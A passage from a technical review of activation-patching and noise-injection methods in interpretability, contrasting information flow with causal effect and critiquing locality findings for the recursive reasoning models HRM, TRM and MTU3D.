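Noise in one variable can affect another even when the information transfer between them is zero. Suppose X and Y each start with a random bit and copy each other's bit at every step. Y at step 6 equals X at step 5, which equals Y at step 4. Y's past therefore predicts Y perfectly and X adds nothing, so the information transfer from X to Y is zero. Yet flipping X at step 5 always flips Y at step 6. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) uses an example of this kind to show that transfer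 entropy, the standard measure of information transfer, can miss a strong influence.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had proposed a measure based on intervention instead. In its simplest form, it is

$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid \hat{x}) \, \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \hat{x})}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, p(y \mid \hat{x}')}$$

The hat means that an experimenter sets X to $x$ rather than waiting for X to take that value. The fraction is the probability of $y$ under that setting divided by its average probability over all settings. If the setting makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In the copying example, setting X makes one value of Y certain, while the average probability of each value is one half, so the measure equals $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit.

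The entries of an impact matrix also come from interventions, but they don't measure this quantity, because Ay and Polani weight each setting by how often X takes that value in normal operation, whereas finite-noise patching draws its changes from a bell curve. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a variable's factual influence, which depends on the values it usually takes, from its potential influence, which includes the effects of values that rarely or never occur. Noise patching is closer to a test of potential influence.

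Ay and Polani also considered injecting noise as a tracer, like dye in a river. Dye works because flows of water add up, so a small amount reveals the undisturbed current. Flows of information don't add up this way, so Ay and Polani advise against treating injected noise as a direct measure of flow in an undisturbed system.

Lizier and Prokopenko show that causal flow can be strong where little information is transferred. They studied a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that each update according to their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under the rule they chose, most of the row repeats a regular background pattern, and patterns called gliders travel across it. From each cell to its right-hand neighbour, causal flow averaged 0.523 bits and information transfer averaged only 0.080 bits. Causal flow was about as strong in the background as in the gliders. Information transfer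 was strong in the gliders but close to zero in the background, where each cell's past already predicts its next state.

Noise patching might likewise find equally strong effects in a quiet corridor, where neighbouring cells maintain a settled pattern, and at a junction from which information about a dead end is spreading. But prediction-based measures can indicate transfer where no influence is possible. Lizier and Prokopenko also measured transfer entropy to a cell two places away in a single step, which is faster than any influence can travel in this automaton. It was still positive because the cells were correlated. Intervening on the source cell would have shown no effect on the other cell after one step.

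### Do information flow and causal effect usually agree?

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested whether information flow could predict the effect of an intervention. They trained 100 small networks, each with three hidden neurons, on artificial data with a true label and a protected attribute (a trait, such as sex, that should not influence decisions). They estimated how much information each connection carried about the label and about the attribute, then removed each connection in turn and measured the change in accuracy and bias.

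Connections with larger flows tended to have larger effects, but a straight line explained only a small part of the variation. The relationship was stronger in networks trained on census data. It was very weak in a network with five hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, perhaps because removing one connection from a larger network hardly changes the output. The flows were still useful for choosing what to change. When Venkatesh and colleagues gradually weakened the parts of the small networks that carried the most information about the attribute relative to the label, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy fell by about 2 points.

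They also describe exceptions in both directions. A neuron can carry a great deal of information but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. Another neuron may carry no information about a message but act as a gate that determines whether the message gets through, so noise there can have a large effect on the output. A gate and a source of information could look the same in an impact matrix.

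### One number for every route

An entry of the impact matrix is a total effect, which combines all the routes from source to target. TRM's module has two layers, so noise at one cell can reach a second cell in the first layer and pass from there to a third cell in the second layer. We can't tell from the entry for the first and third cells whether the second was involved. A direct effect is the part that remains when the experimenter holds all other variables fixed.

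Ay and Polani use a system of four bits to show how different the two can be. W is random, X and Y both copy W, and Z is 1 only if X and Y differ. Changing W changes both copies at once, so Z stays at 0 and the total effect of W on Z is 0 bits. If you hold Y fixed, however, every change in W changes Z, and the effect is 1 bit. A zero in an impact matrix could similarly come from two strong routes that cancel. Path patching, which sends a change along one chosen route, can separate them.

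The entry also doesn't show the direction of the change or what it represents, because it is only the length of a difference vector. A change of 5 could mean that the noise erased a cell's digit, made the network more confident in it, or altered something unrelated to the digit. Saving the difference vectors themselves would preserve some of this information. An experimenter could then decode the changed states, or check whether the same noise pushes a target in the same direction in different puzzles.

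### When a backup hides a cause

Take again a network that can work out a Sudoku digit from either its row or its box, and suppose that one clue in each is enough:

| Where the noise goes | Accuracy at the target |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | .95 |
| Row clue | .95 |
| Box clue | .95 |
| Both clues | .25 |

Adding noise to one site at a time shows no effect of either clue, although together they account for a drop of .70. Finding such a pair requires adding noise to two sites at once. A Sudoku has 3,240 pairs of cells and 85,320 groups of three. Testing all the pairs with ten noise draws each takes 32,401 runs per puzzle, including the clean run.

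Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied hidden interactions of this kind in GPT-2 small, using the task in which "Mary" should follow a sentence about John and Mary. They measured how strongly the model prefers the right name, and used a prompt with three unrelated names as the corrupted input. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the preference when the rest of the network is in state $r$ and one attention head is in state $m$. Noising and denoising then measure the head's contribution as follows:

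$$\text{noising: } Y(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted})$$

$$\text{denoising: } Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted})$$

The noising and denoising effects are equal if the head contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the network does. Otherwise, the noising effect minus the denoising effect is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network.

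One head that copies the right name to the output had a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads. Its noising effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest, because an interaction of −2.281 cancelled most of its contribution. A backup head had a noising effect of 0.05 in the intact model, but 0.31 after Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the main name-copying heads. Three other backup heads had negative interactions with the rest of the network, but disabling the main heads hardly changed their effects. A negative interaction therefore doesn't show which components back each other up.

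Groups of heads can also interact so that disabling more of them does less damage. Disabling all 144 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68, while disabling only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.8. Together, the other 118 heads raise that preference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is disabled.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly. They bound its size by the product of how much the head's output changes, how much everything that bypasses the head changes, and how sharply the response curves. When the two prompts differed by a single word, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of .996. With the three unrelated names the correlation was .509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to .15.

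This calculation needs a second input to put the rest of the network into a corrupted state. Random noise doesn't come from an input, so it doesn't define that state. Vaidvanathan and colleagues make the same point about replacing an activation with an average that no single input produces. An impact matrix measures each site's effect with all other sites in their clean states, so it can't show how much the effect depends on those states.

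### Noise also inserts a signal

If the noise vector has the same length as the state it is added to, and the network rescales the sum to the state's original length, about 71% of the clean vector remains. The rest of the new vector is random. A target may therefore change either because it has lost part of a useful signal or because it responds to the random part.

For example, suppose the source's vector has two numbers. The first varies from puzzle to puzzle with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is always 0. The target adds 0.1 times the first number to 5 times the second. In normal operation, the source moves the target by about 0.08 on average. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both numbers moves it by about 4 on average, which is 50 times as far. Almost all of that effect comes through the second number, which never changes in normal operation.

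An example from Ay and Polani shows why normal behaviour can't rule this out. X and Y both copy a random bit, so they always agree. In one system, Z always copies X, while in another, Z copies X if X and Y agree and is random if they don't. The two systems behave identically until somebody intervenes. If an experimenter holds Y fixed and sets X, the measured flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first system but only about 0.31 bits in the second. The difference comes entirely from states where X and Y disagree, which never occur without intervention.

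This problem may be worse in HRM, because Wang and colleagues counted about 90 independent directions in the H state but only about 30 in the L state. If each state varied only along those directions, noise of equal strength in all 512 dimensions would have about 18% of its squared length in the H state's natural directions, but only 6% in the L state's. Noise in L would then be less natural than noise in H, even at the same signal-to-noise ratio. This could partly explain a difference in reach between the two states.

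### From token swaps to noise detection

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement in 2023. In one experiment, they built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. They either added noise to the subject of each prompt, at the strength Meng and colleagues had used, or replaced it with the other prompt's subject. Then they restored the clean activations of several neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token.

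The effect of restoring layers peaked clearly near layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Anyone looking for the layers that recall a fact would have drawn a much more confident conclusion from the noise experiment.

Their other main experiment, on 500 prompts of the John-and-Mary kind, suggests a reason. In clean runs of GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name put an average of .58 of their attention on it. When noise was added at the second mention of the other name, they put .26 on the right name and .21 on the wrong one. Replacing that mention with the originally right name kept the attention pattern but swapped the names' roles.

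The noise had evidently done more than remove the clue about which name to choose. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally guide the name-copying heads. On a scale where 1 is complete recovery, the preference for the right name recovered to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise.

They called this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper result than noise. They also added their noise at the input, then tested which clean activations repaired the damage. Miyanishi and Morimura add noise directly to an internal state and don't test any repairs, so the figures don't transfer to HRM, but the underlying worry still applies. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention that other researchers have traced some contradictory patching results to how the interventions were built, and they cite work by Grant, Han and colleagues on the divergent representations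 that interventions can create.

More recent evidence comes from *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. While a model processed a sentence, the researchers added noise to the outputs of its attention and MLP layers, then asked it whether anyone had applied a perturbation. They kept the noise weak enough that the models could still correctly answer at least 95% of simple questions about disturbed sentences. Without noise, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise in this range, most answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time.

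Once the noise was strong enough, all the models could tell which of two sentences had been disturbed with about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. For most models, Fornasiere and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the disturbed sentence simply seemed less probable. One model, Olmo, did better than chance even before fine-tuning.

The noise therefore leaves a trace that a language model can use to answer a question, even when the noise does little damage to the model's understanding. This undermines the idea that noise only deletes information, but it doesn't show that noise triggers a special response in HRM or that the trace affects unrelated tasks.

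### Repair and amplification

The measured effect of noise depends as much on how later computation changes the disturbance as on what the noise does at first. Suppose each pass of a recursive model multiplies a small disturbance by 0.5. Half of it remains after one pass, but less than a fifty-thousandth remains after 16. If each pass multiplies it by 1.5 instead, it would be about 650 times as large after 16 passes, unless it reached a limit first. An experimenter who measures the states after one pass sees a modest effect in both cases, but one who measures only the final answer may see no effect in the first case and a changed solution across the whole grid in the second.

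In HRM, both can happen. The two attractors Ren and Liu found in one Sudoku are fixed points, states that another pass leaves unchanged. When the model started near the right one, it reached the correct answer within one or two passes, but it could stay near the wrong one for many passes or permanently. A disturbance that leaves the state near the right fixed point would therefore disappear quickly, though it may have affected many cells first.

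Correct answers aren't always stable even without noise. When HRM solved one of the hard Sudokus it was trained for, further passes didn't change the answer. On very easy puzzles, with only a single row or cell to fill in, it kept a stable answer only about 75% of the time and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Training on partly solved puzzles fixed this. Some of the change that follows noise in the unmodified HRM may therefore come from an existing instability that the noise triggers.

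How long noise lasts may also depend on whether the implementation resets the L state between passes. Ren and Liu say in their appendix that the L state starts from zero in every pass, whereas Miyanishi and Morimura describe both states as carried forward. If the L state is reset, noise in it can outlast a pass only by entering the H state.

Language models can also recover from damaged input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of the input to five language models and two small transformers. The small transformers had learned arithmetic sequences only from clean examples, but often gave the right answer when numbers were missing or altered. To trace the repair, Garg and Beck put clean activations back at individual positions and measured how much the right answer's score changed.

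In the first layer of the larger small transformer, this had about 20 times as much effect at the damaged positions as at the undamaged ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and by the last layers nearly all the effect was at the position that produces the answer. The five language models also showed the shift from damaged to undamaged positions. The site that appears most important in an impact matrix may likewise depend on when the experimenter intervenes and when they read the result.

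Garg and Beck also compared damaged inputs that the models recovered from with those they didn't. They moved the hidden state in steps from its clean value to its damaged value, and compared the answer's score with a straight-line prediction based on the derivative at the clean state. The prediction was close for both groups a quarter of the way along, but at the damaged value its error was about eight times larger for the inputs the models didn't recover from.

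This is a correlation, and it concerns damaged inputs rather than noise inside a network. But it is consistent with HRM, where a network can absorb a disturbance up to some point and responds very differently beyond it. When Garg and Beck trained a small transformer on moderately damaged sequences, it still got half its answers right with 90% of the numbers damaged, up from 40%, and its responses became more nearly linear.

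### The case for noise, and some useful controls

Even Zhang and Nanda, who recommend replacement where possible, accept noise when no suitable replacement exists. Maze cells often have no suitable replacement.

A matched pair can also hide components, because it reveals only those that respond differently to the two inputs. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the names in the John-and-Mary prompts, the noising ranking left out all four heads that help detect a repeated name. When they used three unrelated names, one of these heads ranked second. With noise, the experimenter doesn't have to choose a pair and can treat all sites alike. Noise is therefore well suited to comparing how far disturbances spread from different cells, as long as nobody assumes that the disturbances resemble the network's own signals.

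Treating all sites alike is less fair than it sounds, however, if some states naturally vary much more than others. Noise that matches the natural covariance would deal with part of this problem. The experimenter records the source's vector over many puzzles at the chosen step and calculates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The noise is then

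$$\epsilon_{\text{matched}} = \Sigma^{1/2}\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the usual random vector. In the example with two numbers, this noise would leave the constant number alone and move the target by about 0.08 instead of 4.

Estimating $\Sigma$ takes far more data than the patching experiment. For a vector of 512 numbers, $\Sigma$ has 131,328 distinct entries, and 50 puzzles can reveal at most 49 directions of variation at a given cell. An experimenter would need thousands of puzzles or would have to pool similar cells. Matching the covariance also doesn't guarantee a natural state. If a network only uses two separate clusters of states, one for each answer, matched noise may still produce a state between them.

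Two more runs at the same noise length would help, one with noise only in the natural directions and one with noise only outside them. If the H state looks more local than the L state in the natural directions too, unnatural inputs are a less likely explanation. If the difference appears only with noise outside those directions, it is probably weak evidence about how the network normally works.

Other controls address the remaining problems. Adding noise to selected pairs of sites, such as a row clue and a box clue that determine the same digit, can reveal backups without testing all 3,240 pairs. Reading the states after each pass shows whether the network corrects the disturbance or amplifies it. Adding noise to a part of the maze with no connection to the route gives a baseline for how much the path cells change after a disturbance that should carry no information about the solution.

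## What did the method find in HRM, TRM and MTU3D, and do other probes agree?

In all six combinations of model and puzzle, noise in the H state left more of its effect in the source's neighbourhood than an even spread would have. Miyanishi and Morimura report these locality scores for the within-H channel, which runs from H to H inside one cycle:

| Model and puzzle | Baseline | H to H | 95% interval |
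|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes | .026 | .373 | .361 to .384 |
| HRM, Sudoku | .111 | .374 | .370 to .377 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI | .384 | .619 | .564 to .677 |
| TRM, mazes | .026 | .580 | .567 to .594 |
| TRM, Sudoku | .111 | .193 | .190 to .196 |
| TRM, ARC-AGI | .314 | .754 | .697 to .805 |

The L-to-L score was never higher than the score for H. The gap is clearest in TRM on mazes, where L scored .032, barely above the baseline. On Sudoku, L scored .154 in TRM and .371 in HRM. The H and L scores for HRM on Sudoku differ by only .003 and their intervals overlap, so they give no real reason to rank H above L.

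Miyanishi and Morimura describe the concentration as strongest in TRM. That is true on mazes and ARC-AGI, but on Sudoku TRM's H score is only about half of HRM's.

The intervals are narrow because they measure only how much the score varies between puzzles. Each row comes from a single trained network, and a network of the same design trained from a different random start might score well outside the interval.

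### On Sudoku, the noise stays in its cell rather than its box

The Sudoku scores seem to owe very little to the 3×3 box. In the separate analysis that leaves out the source cell, Miyanishi and Morimura found that the box received close to its baseline share of .10, and that rows and columns were near their baselines too. Suppose the source cell holds a share $s$ of the total change and the rest spreads evenly. The locality score is then

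$$s + .10\,(1 - s)$$

A score of .374 gives $s = .30$, and HRM's L score gives almost the same value. For TRM, $s$ is about .10 for H and .06 for L. In HRM, noise at a cell therefore moved that cell's vector about 35 times as far as it moved a typical other cell's, but whether the other cell was in the same box made little difference.

The Sudoku data mostly show that noise stays where the experimenter put it. This is narrower than Miyanishi and Morimura's summary that H states write within nearby cells or units such as boxes and objects. The maze result may also reflect noise staying at its source, since the maze score combines the source with its two neighbours on the path.

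### Do further cycles spread the effect?

Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that the H state writes locally and that repeated cycles then build these local effects into a wider solution. The cross-HH channel, which follows noise in H into the next cycle, tests the second half of this claim:

| Model and puzzle | Baseline | Within a cycle | Into the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, mazes | .026 | .580 | .039 |
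| TRM, ARC-AGI | .314 | .754 | .434 |
| HRM, Sudoku | .111 | .374 | .338 |
| TRM, Sudoku | .111 | .193 | .210 |

In TRM on mazes, nearly all of the locality disappears within one more cycle. Locality also drops a lot on ARC-AGI and a little in HRM on Sudoku. In TRM on Sudoku, the effect is slightly more local after the extra cycle, but this result is weak evidence either way because Miyanishi and Morimura call several of TRM's cross channels on Sudoku broad or noise-ceiling cases.

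For HRM on mazes, Miyanishi and Morimura report that accuracy losses fade more slowly with distance when the noise crosses into the next cycle. These curves are normalised by the self-drop, so a weak channel could produce the same slow fade through dilution. However, the heatmaps of activation change are also broader across cycles, and a low self-drop wouldn't cause that. They describe the within-H channel as concentrated and reliable, which makes it the best-supported case of local writing in the study.

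The spreading is weak evidence that the cycles assemble a route. Each further update gives attention another chance to carry the noise to other cells, so almost any network of this kind should show wider effects after more updates. Running the same experiment on an untrained copy would show how much of the spread comes from the architecture alone. The evidence would be much better if the trained network spread noise along the solution path and the untrained one spread it everywhere.

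### The Jacobian gives a different ranking

Miyanishi and Morimura also used the Jacobians to calculate what share of each site's sensitivity comes from its own earlier state. They used 191 examples for HRM on mazes, 530 for TRM on mazes and 100 for each of the other combinations.

| Model and puzzle | L | H | More local |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes | .331 | .225 | L |
| HRM, Sudoku | .289 | .205 | L |
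| HRM, ARC-AGI | .541 | .537 | Tie |
| TRM, mazes | .576 | .701 | H |
| TRM, Sudoku | .372 | .368 | Near tie |
| TRM, ARC-AGI | .632 | .681 | H |

Patching never ranked L above H, but the Jacobian did for HRM on both mazes and Sudoku. The two methods agree clearly for TRM on mazes and less clearly for TRM on ARC-AGI, where the Jacobian intervals for H and L overlap.

The different definitions could explain part of the reversal in HRM. Only the patching score counts the two neighbouring cells on the path, and it uses outgoing instead of incoming shares. If H updates passed 15% of their influence to those two cells and L updates passed only 3%, the totals would be about .375 for H and .361 for L. H would then look more local even though less of its influence stays in place.

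There is some evidence against this explanation. Miyanishi and Morimura also grouped the maze cells into corridors and compared the average influence within corridors with the average between them. Their figures imply a ratio of roughly 10 for L and 5 for H, so L is more concentrated at this larger scale too. The comparison isn't decisive, because the within-corridor average seems to include each cell's influence on itself.

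If H is less local than L for small changes but more local for large ones, the claim about HRM on mazes has to state the size of the change.

The Jacobians give some support to the idea that H's influence widens over time. In HRM on mazes, the share of influence from one H state to the next that stays at the same site falls from .900 for the first pair of H updates to .462 for the second. On Sudoku it falls from .480 to .218. The corresponding shares between successive L updates hardly change on mazes, at .263, .261 and .260.

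### Is TRM's L channel broad or diluted?

The largest disagreement concerns TRM's L state on mazes, which scores .576 with the Jacobian and .032 with noise. Since the patching neighbourhood includes the site itself plus its neighbours, the difference in neighbourhood size should push the scores the other way. The same check works for every channel below:

| Channel | Jacobian: the site alone | Patching: the whole neighbourhood |
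|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes, H | .225 | .373 |
| HRM, Sudoku, L | .289 | .371 |
| HRM, Sudoku, H | .205 | .374 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI, H | .537 | .619 |
| TRM, ARC-AGI, H | .681 | .754 |
| TRM, mazes, L | .576 | .032 |
| TRM, mazes, H | .701 | .580 |
| TRM, Sudoku, L | .372 | .154 |
| TRM, Sudoku, H | .368 | .193 |

If both columns measured the same influence in the same direction, the right-hand number would have to be at least as large as the left-hand one. It is for all the HRM channels and for TRM on ARC-AGI, but for TRM on mazes and Sudoku it is smaller for both H and L.

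The direction of normalisation could produce such a failure if a few unstable cells changed a lot after noise anywhere on the path. Those cells would dominate the outgoing effects and leave most of the incoming shares unchanged. They would also appear as bright columns in the heatmap, but Miyanishi and Morimura describe the heatmap for TRM's L state on mazes as broadly distributed. The difference between averaging lengths and using the Frobenius norm is too small to matter here, since it would at most lower a share of .576 to about .52.

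The two remaining causes, the strength of the noise and the number of updates it passes through, are more likely. TRM passes the test only on ARC-AGI, where the noise had a fixed signal-to-noise ratio instead of a target self-drop. If TRM resists noise better than HRM, reaching the 30% target on mazes and Sudoku would take stronger noise, perhaps strong enough for the source's own change to reach its ceiling. But TRM also has four or six L updates per cycle, compared with two in HRM, so noise in a channel that spans several updates would have more chances to spread.

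The contrast between TRM's two states on mazes is even more puzzling, because the same network updates both. If each channel covered a single update, the two would differ only in the puzzle input and the current values of the states. A drop from .580 to .032 seems large for those differences, while the Jacobian's .701 and .576 are about as similar as one might expect from a shared network. Miyanishi and Morimura attribute the broad L channel to weight sharing, but weight sharing by itself should make H and L more alike.

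Dilution of accuracy probably doesn't explain the result, because the locality score uses activation changes and doesn't divide by the self-drop. On a path of 114 cells, a score of .032 means that noise moved the source only about 1.7 times as far as a typical other path cell, if the rest spread evenly. The noise may have disrupted the whole path, which would be a broad effect, or TRM may have removed most of the noise at the source and left small changes everywhere, which would be a diluted one. The locality score is the same in both cases. The raw activation change at the source would distinguish them, since a large change would point to disruption and a small one to repair.

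A noise sweep would test the ceiling explanation. If strong noise caused the low L score, the score should rise towards or above the Jacobian's .576 as the noise gets weaker. If it stays near .03 even for very weak noise, the two methods must be measuring different stretches of the computation.

### Sudoku columns

The Jacobian and patching results disagree most clearly in the Sudoku analysis by box, row and column. In HRM, about 25% of the L state's Jacobian influence on other cells runs between cells in the same column but different boxes, compared with the 7.5% that an even spread would give. In the patching experiment, the share is close to 7.5%.

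Most of the differences in definition don't matter here. Both analyses sum effects over the whole matrix, and two cells in the same column are still in the same column if source and target are swapped, so the difference between incoming and outgoing shares can't explain the result. Averaging the heatmaps over puzzles can't either, because the column pairs are the same in every Sudoku. Using average lengths could lower the column share from .25, but only to about .21.

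Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that this sensitivity to Sudoku's rules is a collective property of the whole representation, which individual features and finite disturbances don't reveal. That could explain why single features miss it, but it explains the noise result poorly, because the noise disturbs all 512 dimensions and so tests the whole representation, as the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian does. More plausibly, the column pattern appears under small changes and disappears when the disturbance is large or has passed through more updates.

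It is also unclear what the column pattern shows about reasoning. The rules of Sudoku are the same for rows and columns, so the pattern looks more like a quirk this network acquired in training than a general strategy for solving the puzzle.

### What do sparse autoencoders add?

Adding noise shows where an effect goes but doesn't identify a feature that causes it. To find such features, Miyanishi and Morimura used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the output scores changed at each cell.

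Some features had recognisable effects. Removing one HRM feature mostly changed a pair of maze corridors, and removing another mostly changed two Sudoku boxes. These were the clearest examples. Many other high-impact features had effects that were spread out or matched the corridors and boxes less well. In the Sudoku analysis by rule, the 30 features with the largest effects in each state averaged close to the baseline.

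Miyanishi and Morimura then checked whether features acted locally at the same positions where the Jacobian was local:

| Puzzle | Correlation in HRM | Correlation in TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | .008 | .016 |
| Sudoku | .478 | .026 |
| ARC-AGI | .152 | .510 |

Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and neither model shows a consistent relationship across puzzles. The maze result for TRM has a large uncertainty because it uses only 114 positions, about the length of one maze path, while the other correlations use between 1,768 and 10,966.

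The two measures can correlate weakly without contradicting each other, because a feature can affect a whole corridor's output without any strong link between neighbouring cells in the next update. The SAE measure also looks at the decoded answer and groups of cells, while the Jacobian measures one state's effect on the next. But a corridor feature found with an SAE can't confirm that noise or derivatives are local at the same cells.

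Rodrigues and Kang give another reason not to overstate the importance of the clearest features. They trained their own SAEs on HRM and found that removing the top 50 features did no more damage than removing 50 random ones. The same was true of a version of HRM trained on Sudoku with gradients that ran through more of the computation. A high-ranking feature that mainly affects two corridors may be real, but it isn't necessarily essential to the solution.

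### L attends more locally in a related model

Attention weights are easy to record without disturbing the network, but they don't capture the MLP layers or the part of each vector that an update carries over unchanged.

In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) measured them in a recurrent model called AIR. Like TRM, AIR uses one network for both states and feeds the puzzle only into the L update. It has four layers instead of TRM's two, and it is trained with HRM's shortcut of computing gradients through only the last two updates. Shen and colleagues trained five copies for each puzzle, so their results depend less on any single network.

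They found that L updates attend more locally than H updates in every layer, on both Sudoku and mazes. On Sudoku, they counted as local the 20 cells that share a row, column or box with a given cell. For cells with no rule violation nearby, the last layer put about .76 of its attention on these cells during L updates and about .52 during H updates. On mazes, the gap was largest for the four closest cells and shrank as the neighbourhood grew.

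This is the reverse of the patching result, in which H was at least as local as L. However, the two results are less opposed than they look, because AIR's H updates are also local, just less so than its L updates. The H updates put about twice as much attention on a Sudoku cell's neighbourhood as an even spread would, which is 20/81, or .25.

Attention and noise can also rank the same updates differently. Imagine a maze of 900 cells with a 114-cell path, and an update that keeps each cell's vector and adds an attention-weighted average of the others. Noise moves the source by 1 unit:

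| Where each cell attends | Share of path change at the source | Share at the source and its two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 900 cells | .89 | .89 |
| Half to each neighbour on the path | .50 | 1.00 |

Attention spread over the whole maze passes so little to any one cell that most of the change stays at the source, whereas attention to the neighbours sends a large change to the adjacent cells. A measure that counts only change at the source as local therefore makes the global update look more local. This might explain why TRM's H state has the higher Jacobian score on mazes, if TRM attends the way AIR does. But it can't explain the very low patching score of TRM's L state, because that score counts changes in adjacent cells as local.

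Shen and colleagues also tested which attention connections the trained models needed. They blocked each cell's attention either to its neighbourhood or to everything else, and measured the share of puzzles the models solved completely. For mazes, the neighbourhood was the surrounding 5×5 square.

| Change to attention | Sudokus solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 71.0% |
| L: neighbourhood blocked | 0.0% | 0.0% |
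| L: neighbourhood only | 12.8% | 1.6% |
| L: random cells only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| H: neighbourhood blocked | 0.8% | 68.5% |
| H: neighbourhood only | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| H: spread evenly over all positions | 36.9% | 67.3% |

L updates need nearby cells on both puzzles, but nearby cells alone aren't enough. For H updates, the result depends on the puzzle. On Sudoku, AIR does almost as well as usual when H can draw only on cells in the same row, column or box, and fails almost completely when H can't draw on them. This fits a local role for H, although the neighbourhood is more than twice the size of a box. On mazes, blocking H's neighbourhood or spreading its attention evenly makes little difference. H may do little there that requires precise communication between cells, in which case noise in H would tend to stay where it is.

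In each pass of AIR, Shen and colleagues changed all four L updates but only the first of the two H updates, because the model decodes its answer from the second. H's apparent tolerance on mazes may be partly due to this smaller intervention.

The five copies also differed widely. With L confined to its neighbourhood on Sudoku, they solved 12.8% of puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points. Variation this large is a good reason to repeat the patching experiment on several trained networks before drawing conclusions about a design.

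Decoding the states directly gave more consistent results. In all five copies for each puzzle, AIR's H state decoded to a complete candidate answer at every step, while its L state left some cells undecided, and those cells changed from step to step. This resembles Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of H as a draft and L as working notes, but the evidence is only suggestive, because AIR's decoder was trained to read H and never L.

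### MTU3D: local at the input, near chance inside

MTU3D builds features for the objects in a 3D scan and hands them to a grounding module, which identifies the object a description refers to. In 30 rooms, Miyanishi and Morimura measured how much of the effect of one object fell on nearby objects:

| Measure | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer after the handoff | .438 | .359 |
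| Patching of one object's input feature | .479 | .359 |
| Recovery patching in each of the four encoder layers | Near baseline | .359 |

Damaging an object's input feature therefore affected nearby objects somewhat more than distant ones. The baseline uses only pairs of different objects. If the score does too, an object's effect on itself can't inflate it, which makes this a better test of preference for neighbours than the maze and Sudoku scores. Miyanishi and Morimura found the input result stable across several checkpoints (saved versions of the trained model).

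Inside the encoder, restoring an object's state in a damaged run did not help nearby objects more than distant ones, but attention and Jacobian scores in the same layers were well above the baseline. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that MTU3D's architecture favours nearby objects but that this preference doesn't build up into causal locality with depth.

The difference might also arise because the input experiment is a noising test and the encoder experiment is a denoising test. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two aren't symmetric. Separating the effect of depth from the effect of the test would require running both tests at both places.

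The input experiment may not have used random noise, since Miyanishi and Morimura set the object's vector to zero in the scenes they illustrate. The work on MTU3D therefore tests the general idea of measuring spatial reach by intervention, but it provides little evidence about finite-noise patching.

The descriptions of the radius don't quite match either. The radius takes in about seven nearby objects per source in the methods section, but about five in the appendix caption. The caption also equates the share of impact inside the radius with the object's locality score, yet lists shares of .73 to .95 for objects whose scores are about .65. These differences don't overturn the average result, but a replication would need to establish which definition produced it.

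Miyanishi and Morimura take the contrast with MTU3D as a sign that the shift from local to global effects in HRM and TRM comes from recursion. This one comparison can't show that recursion is the cause, because MTU3D also differs from the puzzle solvers in size, training data, task and type of intervention. A puzzle solver of the same size without recursion would be a more useful comparison.

### The limits Miyanishi and Morimura acknowledge

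They compare released models with different accuracies and restrict their claims to those models' mechanisms. They note that every result depends on how they define a neighbourhood. For example, an ARC-AGI rule may relate objects of different colours, and distance in a room ignores contact and viewpoint.

They also have no measurements from earlier in training, so they don't know whether H becomes local before the models learn to solve puzzles, or whether its effects start to spread farther when accuracy rises. They propose tracking the scores over training to find out.

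As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the locality scores. Rodrigues and Kang cite the work and describe their own questions as complementary. They found that the roles of H and L in HRM change with the puzzle: H carries the evolving solution on Sudoku, while L carries the intermediate path on mazes. This is evidence against assigning either state one fixed job. Ren and Liu didn't separate H from L. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* used SAEs on TRM and found that, on Sudoku, TRM forms a hypothesis early, after which its features settle into nearly periodic patterns that mostly stabilise the answer. This is consistent with patching in an early window, but it doesn't test how far noise spreads between cells.

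## What do other interventions show that noise does not?

Random noise contains no information about any particular maze or Sudoku, so its effects can't show what a state normally conveys. To study that, Rodrigues and Kang ran HRM on a donor puzzle, saved its H or L state at a given pass, and used it to replace the corresponding state in a run on a target puzzle.

### States from another puzzle

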